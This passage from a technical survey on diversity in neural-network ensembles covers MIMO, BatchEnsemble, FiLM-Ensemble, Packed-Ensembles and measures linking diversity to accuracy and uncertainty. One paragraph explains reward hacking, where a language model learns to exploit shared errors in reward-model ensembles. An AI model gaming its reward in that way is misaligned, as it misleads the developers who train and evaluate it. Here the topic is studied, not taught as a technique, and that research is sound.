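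This pressure separates the neurons into two groups, but the groups don't have to encode different features. Both learn from the same training set, so they could learn the same features, as separate networks partly do.

In one of three tests of this separation, Havasi and colleagues took a small network with three convolutional layers, moved gradually from one sub-network's weights to another's, and measured accuracy along the path. Only the first and last layers changed, since the sub-networks share the rest. MIMO's three sub-networks lay in separate basins, while three plain heads all lay in the same one. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because plain heads differ only in their last layer, where the convex loss rules out a barrier between two good solutions.

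Diversity can also be measured by disagreement and by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities. By these measures, TreeNet and BatchEnsemble were more diverse than plain heads on CIFAR-10 but still clearly correlated. MIMO was more diverse than both, and as diverse as separately trained networks.

Finally, they checked which neurons respond to which image. With two images, the response of a neuron with value $a$ to image 1 is

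$$V_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x_2}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{x_1}\, a(x_1, x_2)\bigr]$$

$V_1$ is the variance of a neuron's activation $a$ as image 1 changes and image 2 stays fixed, averaged over many choices of image 2. $V_2$ is the same measure with the two images swapped. If $a = 3u_1 + 0.1u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are features of images 1 and 2 and each has variance 1, then $V_1$ is 9 and $V_2$ is 0.01, so the neuron belongs to the first sub-network. Almost all of the 8,190 neurons in ResNet28-10 responded to only one of the two images.

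These tests show that the sub-networks use different neurons and make different predictions, but none compares what the two groups of neurons encode. One could make this comparison by putting the same image in both slots and calculating CKA between the groups, with two separately trained networks as a baseline.

The table shows results for ResNet28-10 on CIFAR-100.

| Design | Members | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
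|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| Plain heads | 3 | 79.5% | 0.834 | 0.048 |
| TreeNet | 3 | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.047 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 | 81.5% | 0.740 | 0.056 |
| MIMO | 3 | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 82.7% | 0.666 | 0.021 |

Designs with more separate members mostly did better, but plain heads also had a much lower ECE than the single network. If the heads' predictions were as similar here as on CIFAR-10, averaging them can't explain the lower ECE. The cause could instead be other effects of the extra heads or the longer training (250 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of 200).

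### How many sub-networks fit?

Separate sub-networks waste much of a network's capacity. If $M$ sub-networks divide each layer's neurons equally, each can use only $1/M^2$ of the weights between two layers, because it has $1/M$ of the neurons on each side. With three sub-networks, each uses a ninth of the weights, and the two thirds that would connect different sub-networks go unused.

In ResNet28-10, Havasi and colleagues found that the sub-networks became less accurate as their number $M$ grew, and that the ensemble did best with two to four. A standard ResNet-50 did not have enough capacity for even two independent sub-networks on ImageNet, so they gave both sub-networks the same training image with probability $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the sub-networks are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ they always see the same image, much like ordinary output heads on a shared network. With $\rho = 0.6$,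 accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for a single network. TreeNet, whose members share all their early features, reached 78.1%. When capacity is limited, sharing some features can improve accuracy more than keeping the members independent.

Sub-networks do worse when the network they share is smaller. In *FiLM-Ensemble*, Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues (2022) trained MIMO with four members on CIFAR-100 and got 48.0% accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 78.0% for a single network. They suspect that the network's body split into sub-networks with too few channels each. In *Ex uno plures*, Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021) found that two members worked best in ResNet-18 and that even three did poorly.

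Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, seem to contradict this. Their four-member MIMO with ResNet-18 reached 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about the same as a single network. However, they list it with $\rho = 1$. If the symbol means the same as in the original MIMO paper, all the members saw the same image, so the result did not test independent sub-networks.

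### Giving each member its own weights

Laurent and colleagues propose Packed-Ensembles, which divides each layer's channels into groups and removes all connections between groups, so each member is a narrower network with its own weights. To make up for the lost capacity, the method widens the layers by a factor $\alpha$. Each of $M$ members then has $(\alpha/M)^2$ times the weights of the original network, and the ensemble has $\alpha^2/M$ times. With four members and $\alpha = 2$, each member is half as wide as the original and the total number of weights stays the same. Each member's channels can also be divided into smaller groups, which reduces the total.

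On CIFAR-100, the packed version of ResNet-50 reached 81.2% accuracy with 15.6 million weights, while a deep ensemble reached 80.9% with 94.8 million. With ResNet-18, the packed version was less accurate than the deep ensemble (76.4% versus 78.2%), which Laurent and colleagues again attribute to limited capacity.

The members share no weights, so they should be about as free to learn different features as small separate networks. Laurent and colleagues measured the members' diversity by the mutual information of their outputs. To test which sources of randomness this diversity requires, they removed differences in starting weights, in batches of training images, and in how the hardware rounds its calculations. Any one of the three was often enough to make the members about as diverse as all three together. Rounding differences could make members diverge even when they began with the same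 weights and saw the same batches.

Zhang and colleagues instead use pruning to divide the weights of one network into non-overlapping sets, one for each member. They train the network, select the most useful fifth of its weights as the first member, and fine-tune that member alone. They then repeat the process with the remaining weights until they have five members. All members share a last layer with random weights that training never changes, whereas plain heads share the earlier layers and have separate last layers.

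Zhang and colleagues measured diversity with inter-rater agreement, which extends error consistency from pairs to a whole ensemble. Lower values mean more diversity. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. The row for random sets uses a simpler version of the method, which divides the weights at random and trains the last layer. Dropout makes several predictions with one network, switching off a new random selection of weights or neurons each time.

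| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.708 | 0.776 |
| Random non-overlapping sets | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Selected sets, fixed last layer | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.581 | 0.652 |

The non-overlapping members were almost as diverse as separate networks on CIFAR-10 and about as diverse on CIFAR-100. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because members in the full method averaged 73.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.7% in the deep ensemble. One ResNet-18 also fitted ten members with good results, far more members than with MIMO. This is probably because the method sets which connections each member keeps, while MIMO's sub-networks compete for neurons during training. The method saves storage but not training time, because the members train one after another.

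Inter-rater agreement is calculated from the members' errors, so it can't show whether their features differ. The earlier hash comparison of pruned members measured features directly, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

*Structured Ensembles* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) selects the ensemble members before training. Each member has a scaling factor for every neuron in an untrained network, and a penalty keeps the members' factors dissimilar. The method then extracts each member's most important neurons. This encourages members to start from different neurons, but different neurons can still learn the same features.

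### BatchEnsemble: one set of weights, rescaled

In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same neurons. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, define the weights of member $i$ in each layer as

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. In effect, the member multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies the shared weights $W$, and multiplies the results by $s_i$.

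A member can therefore strengthen an input that detects ears and weaken one that detects fur, but the change applies to every neuron in the layer. The member cannot make one neuron rely more on ears and another more on fur unless $W$ already does so. For example, in a layer with two inputs and two outputs, a member that doubles three of the four shared weights must also double the fourth.

Zamyatin and colleagues tested how much diversity BatchEnsemble allows by training four-member ensembles with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.032, compared with 0.034 for a single network and 0.007 for a deep ensemble. Its accuracy was 93.8%, slightly below the single network's 94.1%. On heavily corrupted images, its ECE was 0.308, compared with 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the deep ensemble.

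They measured the members' divergence by mutual information:

| Test images | BatchEnsemble | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| House numbers (OOD) | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members barely differed, even on out-of-distribution images. One variant gave each member more weights of its own by rescaling the weights inside each convolutional filter. Divergence on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.010, still about a quarter of the deep ensemble's, and accuracy fell to 93.1%.

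Zamyatin and colleagues then trained a small fully connected network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed, whether on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1. The deep ensemble's members disagreed much more often and had far less similar weights, though dissimilar weights are only weak evidence of diversity. Because near-identical weights allow little difference in features, the MNIST experiment is the clearest evidence that weight-sharing members can learn the same features.

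It may not apply to every version of BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference from the original results to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Other papers' results on CIFAR-100 are broadly consistent with this:

| Source | Network | BatchEnsemble epochs | Change in accuracy from a single network |
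|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | ResNet-32, four times as wide | 375 | +2.0 points |
| Laurent and colleagues | ResNet28-10 | 200 | +2.0 |
| Havasi and colleagues | ResNet28-10 | 250 | +1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 500 | +1.3 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 200 | −0.3 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 200 | −1.0 |
| Laurent and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 75 | −3.9 |
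| Laurent and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 200 | −11.7 |

BatchEnsemble helped in all the widened networks, but in networks of ordinary width it helped only with very long training. However, the four gains come from four papers with different training recipes. In some of them, the single network trained for fewer epochs than BatchEnsemble, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

The starting values also differed. Wen and colleagues set the entries of $r_i$ and $s_i$ to random signs, +1 or −1, so any two members start with the same sign on about half their weights, and their weight vectors are almost perpendicular. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so two members start with a cosine similarity of about $1/1.25^2$, or 0.64. The similarity ended near 1 on MNIST, so training seems to have made the members more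 alike. Wen and colleagues also gave each member a different part of every training batch, while Zamyatin and colleagues showed all the images to every member.

Wen and colleagues measured BatchEnsemble's functional diversity in the original paper, although Zamyatin and colleagues write that the paper did not analyse it. Using disagreement divided by the error rate on CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues found BatchEnsemble more diverse than dropout but less diverse than a deep ensemble. With half the training data or less, it was about as diverse as the deep ensemble. They attribute this to weights staying closer to their starting values when there is little data to fit, which gives the random signs more influence. In Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, BatchEnsemble was less diverse than dropout. Repeating those tests with random signs would show how much of the difference between the two papers' results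 comes from the starting values.

### Is FiLM-Ensemble more diverse than a deep ensemble?

FiLM-Ensemble also shares nearly all its weights, but it gives each member $m$ its own multiplier and offset for every channel $F$:

$$F^m = \gamma^m F + \beta^m$$

The offset matters because a ReLU usually follows. Suppose a channel has values of −1, 1 and 3 on three images. With a multiplier of 1 and no offset, the ReLU outputs 0, 1 and 3. An offset of −2 changes this to 0, 0 and 1, and a multiplier of −1 with no offset gives 1, 0 and 0. So one shared filter can respond to different images in different members. Later layers combine these responses, so the differences can grow.

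The multipliers start at random positive and negative values, and a setting called the gain controls their spread. With a gain near zero, all members start almost identical and the ensemble collapses towards a single model. Sixteen members add only 1.3% to the number of weights in ResNet-18.

Turkoglu and colleagues report that FiLM-Ensemble "achieves more diverse representations" as members are added, and that it is more diverse than a deep ensemble. They base this on the disagreement rate and KL divergence between members' predictions on CIFAR-10. FiLM-Ensemble's disagreement rate was between 6.9% and 9.2%, depending on the number of members, compared with 6.8% for the deep ensemble. Both measures compare outputs, so they don't show that the representations are more diverse.

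The claim needs a correction for accuracy even if it is only about predictions. The disagreement rate is not divided by the error rate, and FiLM-Ensemble was less accurate than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. If FiLM-Ensemble's members made 35% more errors than the separate networks, disagreement would rise from 6.8% to 9.2% even if the ratio of disagreement to error stayed the same.

In a deep ensemble, adding a network doesn't change the others, so the average disagreement between pairs should stay about the same as the ensemble grows, as it did here. In FiLM-Ensemble it rose, so adding members must have changed how the existing ones behaved. They may have learned more varied features, or they may have become less accurate as more members shared the same weights. Reporting the accuracy of individual members for each ensemble size would help distinguish these explanations.

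The method seems to avoid the near-total collapse of BatchEnsemble in small networks. With four members in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 79.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038, compared with 77.7% and 0.052 for BatchEnsemble and 81.6% and 0.041 for the deep ensemble.

### Sharing whole blocks

*Virtual neural networks* (Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues, 2026) builds many ensemble members from a few networks and trains them all together. It cuts each network into blocks of layers, then assembles each member by choosing the block at each position at random from one of the networks. Two networks with five blocks each allow $2^5 = 32$ different members.

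The members disagreed less often than those of a deep ensemble but had a higher KL divergence. This is possible because KL divergence, like mutual information, can be high when members agree on the class and low when they disagree. Whether the ensemble appears more or less diverse than separate networks therefore depends on which measure a paper reports.

The design may also limit how much the features differ, because each block has to work with the output of any block that can come before it. This is similar to model stitching, but without a trained layer to translate between blocks. It should push the blocks at each level towards compatible representations. Comparing these representations with CKA, or swapping blocks between separately trained networks as a control, would test this.

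### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Members that start from the same pretrained model inherit the same features, and fine-tuning may change these only slightly, even if each member is trained separately. Turkoglu and colleagues warn that methods such as BatchEnsemble, MIMO and their own depend on variation between members, which starting from the same pretrained model may reduce.

Low-rank adapters are a common way to build such ensembles cheaply. They keep the pretrained matrix $W$ fixed and give each member a small correction:

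$$W_i = W + B_i A_i$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has 16.8 million weights. If $B_i$ has eight columns and $A_i$ eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Unlike BatchEnsemble, the correction can change one neuron's inputs without rescaling those of all the others. But $B_i$ usually starts at zero, so all members initially compute the same function, and any differences in their features have to develop during fine-tuning.

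Whether sub-networks learn different features matters for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, so it can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if an answer that exploits an error in one doesn't also score too high on the others.

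*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose models also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but those with different pretraining seeds generalised better. Some reward hacking remained even then, because all the reward models made similar errors.

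A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's error is the sum of three independent parts with variances $D$, $P$ and $F$, which come from the shared training data, pretraining and fine-tuning. For an average of $k$ models, the expected squared error is

$$D + P + \frac{F}{k} \quad\text{(same pretraining)}, \qquad D + \frac{P+F}{k} \quad\text{(different pretraining)}$$

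With $D=1$, $P=2$ and $F=2$, a single model has an expected squared error of 5. An ensemble of five models has an error of 3.4 if they share the same pretraining and 1.8 if their pretraining differs. Adding more models never reduces the error below $D$.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, this training converges to the language model that the true reward would produce if the reward models' errors average to zero. If the reward models share a bias, it converges instead to a language model that has learned the biased reward. The paper uses this result to explain the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

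## Do more diverse ensembles classify more accurately?

More diverse ensembles tend to classify more accurately when their members are individually as accurate as those of less diverse ensembles. In practice, members that disagree more are often less accurate, and the ensemble can lose more accuracy from this than it gains from combining them. Almost all the evidence concerns members' predictions and errors, so it is only weak evidence about whether different features help.

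### Ten measures and a weak link to accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity with the benefit of combining classifiers, mostly by majority vote. All ten use only whether each member is right or wrong on each input. Four of them compare members in pairs. Let $N^{11}$ be the number of inputs that both members get right, $N^{00}$ the number that both get wrong, and $N^{10}$ and $N^{01}$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. With $N$ inputs in total, the pairwise measures are:

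- disagreement, $(N^{10}+N^{01})/N$, which ignores cases where two members give different wrong answers;
- double fault, $N^{00}/N$;
- the correlation between the members' lists of right (1) and wrong (0) answers;
- the Q statistic, $Q = \dfrac{r-1}{r+1}$, where $r = \dfrac{N^{11}N^{00}}{N^{10}N^{01}}$.

Two members with 80% accuracy each might both be right on 72 of 100 images and both wrong on 12. Their disagreement would then be 0.16, their double fault 0.12, their correlation 0.5 and their Q 0.86.

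The other six measures describe the whole ensemble. The Kohavi–Wolpert variance is disagreement times a constant, and inter-rater agreement is disagreement corrected for accuracy. The "difficulty" measure is the variance across inputs in the share of members that are right. It is high when some inputs are easy for every member and others are hard for every member.

In simulations, Kuncheva and Whitaker gave all members about the same accuracy and all pairs about the same Q. Every diversity measure then had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 in absolute value with the ensemble's gain over its best member (some measures fall as diversity rises). They next listed all 563 possible ensembles of three equally accurate classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 inputs. The correlations with majority-vote accuracy were only 0.51 to 0.74.

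Two of these ensembles show why:

| Members that are right | Inputs in ensemble A | Inputs in ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | 3 |
| Two | 10 | 22 |
| One | 13 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 57% | 83% |

The members of each ensemble split on 23 inputs, so the average disagreement is 0.51 in both. But the majority vote is wrong on 13 of those inputs in ensemble A and on only one in ensemble B. Ensemble A is less accurate than its own members, which are each 60% accurate. Disagreement can't distinguish the two ensembles because it is the same whether one or two of the three members are right.

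Diversity was even more weakly linked to accuracy on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles to diagnose breast cancer, each with three simple classifiers that used different cell measurements. No diversity measure correlated above 0.47 with the gain in accuracy over the best member, whatever rule combined the outputs. Some correlations had the wrong sign, meaning that ensembles whose members shared more errors gained slightly more. On two other datasets, with nine classifiers per ensemble, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30.

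Double fault sometimes correlated much more strongly, reaching −0.95 in one test with small neural networks. But it counts inputs that both members of a pair get wrong, so it partly measures accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva had similarly found that, of ten measures, only double fault and difficulty correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting, which they attributed to an indirect connection with accuracy.

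### Less accurate members disagree more

Raw disagreement also depends on how accurate the members are, which is why Fort and colleagues divide it by the error rate. Kuncheva and Whitaker derive the exact relationship. If $\bar p$ is the members' average accuracy and $\kappa$ their inter-rater agreement, then

$$\text{average disagreement} = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(1-\kappa)$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, members with 95% accuracy have a disagreement of about 0.05, while members with 60% accuracy have 0.24. The weaker ensemble looks five times as diverse, although its errors overlap just as much after correcting for chance. Comparing strong and weak ensembles can therefore make diversity seem harmful merely because weak members disagree more.

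The confound with member accuracy doesn't affect all measures equally. Across 500 ensembles for each combination of dataset and method, Kuncheva and Whitaker found little or no relationship between Q and the members' average accuracy. But even among ensembles with equally accurate members, they found no clear tendency for those with a lower Q to do better, so the confound can't be the only reason for the weak correlations.

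Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, deal with the confound by dividing both disagreement and improvement by the average error rate:

$$\text{disagreement–error ratio} = \frac{\text{average disagreement rate}}{\text{average error}}, \qquad \text{improvement rate} = \frac{\text{average error}-\text{ensemble error}}{\text{average error}}$$

The disagreement rate is again the share of all inputs on which two members predict different classes. If members are wrong on 10% of inputs, two members disagree on 6%, and the majority vote is wrong on 8%, the disagreement–error ratio is 0.6 and the improvement rate is 0.2.

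For $K$ classes, Theisen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \text{improvement rate} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The proof needs a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. For every $t$ between 0 and ½, the share of members that are wrong on an input must fall between $t$ and ½ at least as often as it falls between ½ and $1-t$. Ensemble A violates this, because it has 10 inputs on which one member is wrong and 13 on which two are. Ensemble B satisfies it, as did the real ensembles they checked.

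With two classes, the lower bound is the ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 1.5 guarantees that voting removes at least half of the errors. With ten classes, the lower bound is above zero only when the ratio exceeds 1.44. For a ratio of 0.6, the theorem shows only that voting removes at most 60% of the errors, which is a weak limit.

The measured relationship was much tighter than the theorem requires. Theisen and colleagues varied model size in eight combinations of model and dataset. The correlation between the two quantities was at least 0.96 in six of them and about 0.8 in the other two.

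Large modern networks mostly had low ratios. In a study of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks that fitted their training data perfectly, and these ensembles improved least. Ensembles of 25 BERT models had ratios below 1 and small gains on all seven language tasks, even though each model was pretrained separately. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept their high ratios. A tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so it cannot become larger than the task requires.

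These correlations come from changing the models' size, so they don't show the effect of deliberately making the members more diverse while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Raising and lowering diversity during training

Abe and colleagues ran that experiment in their 2023 paper. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with four members each (three for ImageNet). The members trained together, with an added term that rewarded or penalised predictive diversity. There were four versions of this term. One used the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class, two used forms of Jensen–Shannon divergence, and one used the Jensen gap, the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. With the Jensen gap, the training loss is

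$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average member loss} + \gamma \times \text{Jensen gap}$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training. A negative $\gamma$ rewards diversity by shifting weight from the members' own losses to the loss of their averaged output (the ensemble's loss). At $\gamma=-0.9$, the ensemble's loss has weight 0.9 and the members' average loss has weight 0.1. A positive $\gamma$ penalises diversity.

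The effect on accuracy depended on network size. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet.

| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity rewarded | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Diversity penalised | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

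On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy. Rewarding diversity lowered this to 71.1% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma=-0.9$, while a mild penalty on diversity gave 71.4%. The rewards made predictions on test images more diverse, but in the large networks the average member's loss rose by more than the Jensen gap did, so the ensemble got worse.

Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that a probability can't exceed 1, so a member that is already confident and correct can change substantially only by getting worse. Suppose two members both give the correct class 0.98. If training forces their probabilities to differ by 0.4, the best they can do is 1 and 0.6. Their average drops to 0.8, and the ensemble's NLL on that image rises from 0.02 to 0.22. If both members had started at 0.5, they could have moved to 0.7 and 0.3 without changing the average.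 Large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions, so forcing them to differ can hurt the ensemble much more than it can help.

This matters because the reward also affects images that the ensemble would otherwise get right. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the members trained with the reward differed most. The same was true of small networks, but these make fewer confident, correct predictions in the first place.

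Two further experiments support the explanation. When large networks predicted a number instead of a class, rewarding diversity could help. Such outputs have no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Rewarding diversity also did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions. Abe and colleagues hypothesise that penalising diversity is harmless in large networks because it reduces the variation between training runs, much as making the networks larger does.

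### Members that differ without getting worse

Diversity can also come from combining networks with different designs or training methods, which need not make any of them worse. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image models. They paired a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it by increasing degrees: first only in random initialization, then in training settings such as the learning rate, architecture, training objective, and finally training data. Their main comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in the models' individual accuracy largely don't confound the results.

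The more differently the two models were trained, the more images only one of them classified correctly, and the more accurate the pair became. The largest gain came from pairing ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a model trained on a separate, very large collection of captioned images. ResNet-50 alone had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%.

The pairs' advantage came partly from disagreeing more and partly from resolving a larger share of their disagreements correctly. When two models disagree, the average usually follows the more confident one. Two ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starts were about equally confident whichever of them was right. When a ResNet-50 was paired with CLIP, another model trained on captioned images, each model was more confident on the images that only it got right. CLIP did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on animals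 and other natural subjects.

Even a much weaker model can help if its errors are different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. But the benefit varies widely between pairs. Adding ALIGN raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9% for one model, but only from 82.9% to 83.2% for another.

Some of these gains probably come from extra data rather than from diversity itself. ALIGN and CLIP learned from images that the ResNet-50 never saw, so combining them with it also adds information. An ensemble whose members all train on the same dataset doesn't get this benefit.

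The results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues are consistent with those of Abe and colleagues, because an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the Jensen gap. If a change in training raises the average loss from 0.30 to 0.36, it improves the ensemble only if the gap grows by more than 0.06. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues chose models of similar accuracy, so the extra diversity barely raised the average loss. The diversity rewards that Abe and colleagues used on large networks raised the average loss by more than they widened the gap. In terms of the disagreement–error ratio, choosing models of similar accuracy raises disagreement while error stays about the same, whereas the rewards raise both.

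Abe and colleagues found the same benefit from mixing architectures. They formed over 1,000 mixed ensembles of four networks from 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. When the members' average loss was equal, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of four networks with the same architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions, so choosing members for their diversity may mean passing over better ones. For random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest was the best.

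### Does the Jensen gap explain the gains?

In *Agree to Disagree*, which shares its title with the 2021 paper on explanations, Wang and Wang (2025) argue that a positive Jensen gap does not show that an ensemble is worth using. The gap compares the ensemble with its average member, but an ensemble is worth using only if it beats its best member. The gap is never negative, even when the best member does better alone. For example, if one member always gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1, their average NLL is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69, a gap of 0.51. The first member alone has an NLL of 0.11.

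Wang and Wang offer a different explanation, which they call distributional equivalence. Networks that differ only in their random seeds give different probabilities for any one image, but over the whole test set their probabilities for the correct class have nearly the same distribution. To check this, they trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of ten model designs and three datasets. For one design on CIFAR-10, they compared all 4,950 pairs of networks using a standard statistical test on 1,000 images and found almost no significant differences.

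The argument is right that a positive gap doesn't show that an ensemble beats its best member, but the proposed alternative still relies on the gap. Wang and Wang prove that if all members have the same distribution of probabilities, they have the same expected loss. The best member is then no better than the average one, so the ensemble's advantage over the best member equals the average Jensen gap.

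Their own formula confirms this. They use the Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct class, and treat each member as giving that class a probability of either 0 or 1. If a share $q$ of members is right about an image, the members' average score is $1-q$ and the ensemble's is $(1-q)^2$. The difference, $q(1-q)$, is the Jensen gap for that image. The average of this gap over all images is the improvement that Wang and Wang derive.

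One step in their proof that the ensemble beats every member also applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The theorem is still true, and the simplest repair is to apply the inequality correctly, which shows that the ensemble's loss on every image is at most the members' average loss. Averaging over images then gives the result, because all members have the same expected loss. Distributional equivalence explains why the average is a fair standard of comparison when members share a design, but it doesn't apply to a mixture of strong and weak models.

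The paper's most useful result is a formula that predicts the Brier score of a large ensemble from two of its members. Suppose each member is right on 80% of images and both are right on 72%. The formula predicts a Brier score of $0.72 - 2(0.8) + 1 = 0.12$ for an unlimited number of members, compared with 0.20 for one. With $M$ members, the expected score is $0.12 + 0.08/M$, or 0.136 for five. The improvement from one member to an unlimited number, 0.08, is half the fraction of images that only one of the two members gets right (0.16). Disagreement between equally accurate members therefore determines the gain in Brier score, although, as ensembles A and B show, it does not determine the gain in accuracy.

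### Does diversity in attribution predict the gain?

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested a measure closer to features. Safety engineers sometimes build several versions of a critical system with different designs so that they are less likely to fail together. Rosales and colleagues reasoned that models basing their predictions on different parts of an image might also share fewer failures.

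They made a gradient saliency map for each member and measured how much the maps differed at each pixel $p$ and colour channel $c$:

$$A = \sum_{c}\sum_{p} \mathrm{Var}(a_{c,p})$$

where $a_{c,p}$ is a member's attribution score and the variance is across members. They trained 14 models of several architectures on ImageNet and formed all 364 possible ensembles of three. For each, they compared attribution diversity and disagreement with the ensemble's gain over its best member.

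Ensembles tended to gain more accuracy when their attribution diversity was higher, and less when their members disagreed more. Both trends also appeared on a newer ImageNet test set and on images with four kinds of corruption, such as added lines or water drops. For corrupted images, however, the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than either measure of diversity.

The negative result for disagreement is probably due to its confound with accuracy. The 14 models ranged from small, weak networks to much stronger ones, and a weak member both disagrees often and lowers the ensemble's accuracy relative to its best member. A second experiment supports this explanation. Rosales and colleagues formed 165 ensembles from 11 sub-networks of similar size that shared weights inside one larger network. Among these ensembles, disagreement and attribution diversity both correlated strongly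 and positively with the gain. The gains were only less than 0.04%, which fits the earlier finding that sub-networks with shared weights often behave very similarly.

Attribution diversity may therefore have done better in the first experiment mainly because it depends less on how weak the members are, rather than because it captures useful differences in features. The measure's formula, as written, also doesn't put the maps on a common scale, so a network with larger gradients can raise the score even if it relies on the same pixels as the others. The 364 ensembles are also far from independent, since each model belongs to 78 of them.

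This is the only study in this section that uses a feature-level measure to predict how much individual ensembles gain. Abe and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that diversify features, and the other studies of ensemble gains measure diversity from predictions or errors.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues come closest to a second example. They combined randomly chosen features from a ResNet-50 and another model, using no more features in total than the ResNet-50 has, and trained a linear classifier on them. The mixture did better than either model's full set, and the improvement was larger when the two models' training differed more. The kinds of training that produced more complementary features thus also produced better ensembles. But the comparison is between broad categories of training, and differences in data or objective could have caused both the more complementary features and the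 better ensembles.

Dereka and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by making members' activation maps less similar, which barely changed accuracy. A stronger test of whether feature similarity predicts the accuracy gain from ensembling would use many ensembles whose members are equally accurate, and measure both how much the members disagree and how similar their features are. If feature similarity still predicted the gain among ensembles with the same disagreement, it would add information that the outputs alone do not provide.

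## Do more diverse ensembles give better uncertainty?

More diverse predictions lower an ensemble's negative log-likelihood as long as the individual members are no worse. Averaging diverse predictions also makes the ensemble less confident, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are already well calibrated. Members disagree more about out-of-distribution inputs, but researchers dispute how much this adds to the uncertainty already in each member's own probabilities.

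### One change, three effects

A small example shows why NLL, calibration and OOD detection have to be judged separately. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and each image has two cues, outline and fur. Each cue indicates the correct animal in 80% of images, and their errors are independent. An ensemble has two members, one that uses outline and one that uses fur. Each member assigns a probability of 0.8 to the animal its cue indicates, so each is perfectly calibrated on its own.

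If both members use the outline, their average is the same as either one alone, with an accuracy of 80%, an NLL of 0.500 and an ECE of 0. If one uses the outline and the other uses the fur, there are two cases:

| Cues | Share of images | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.8 | 94% |
| Conflict | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |

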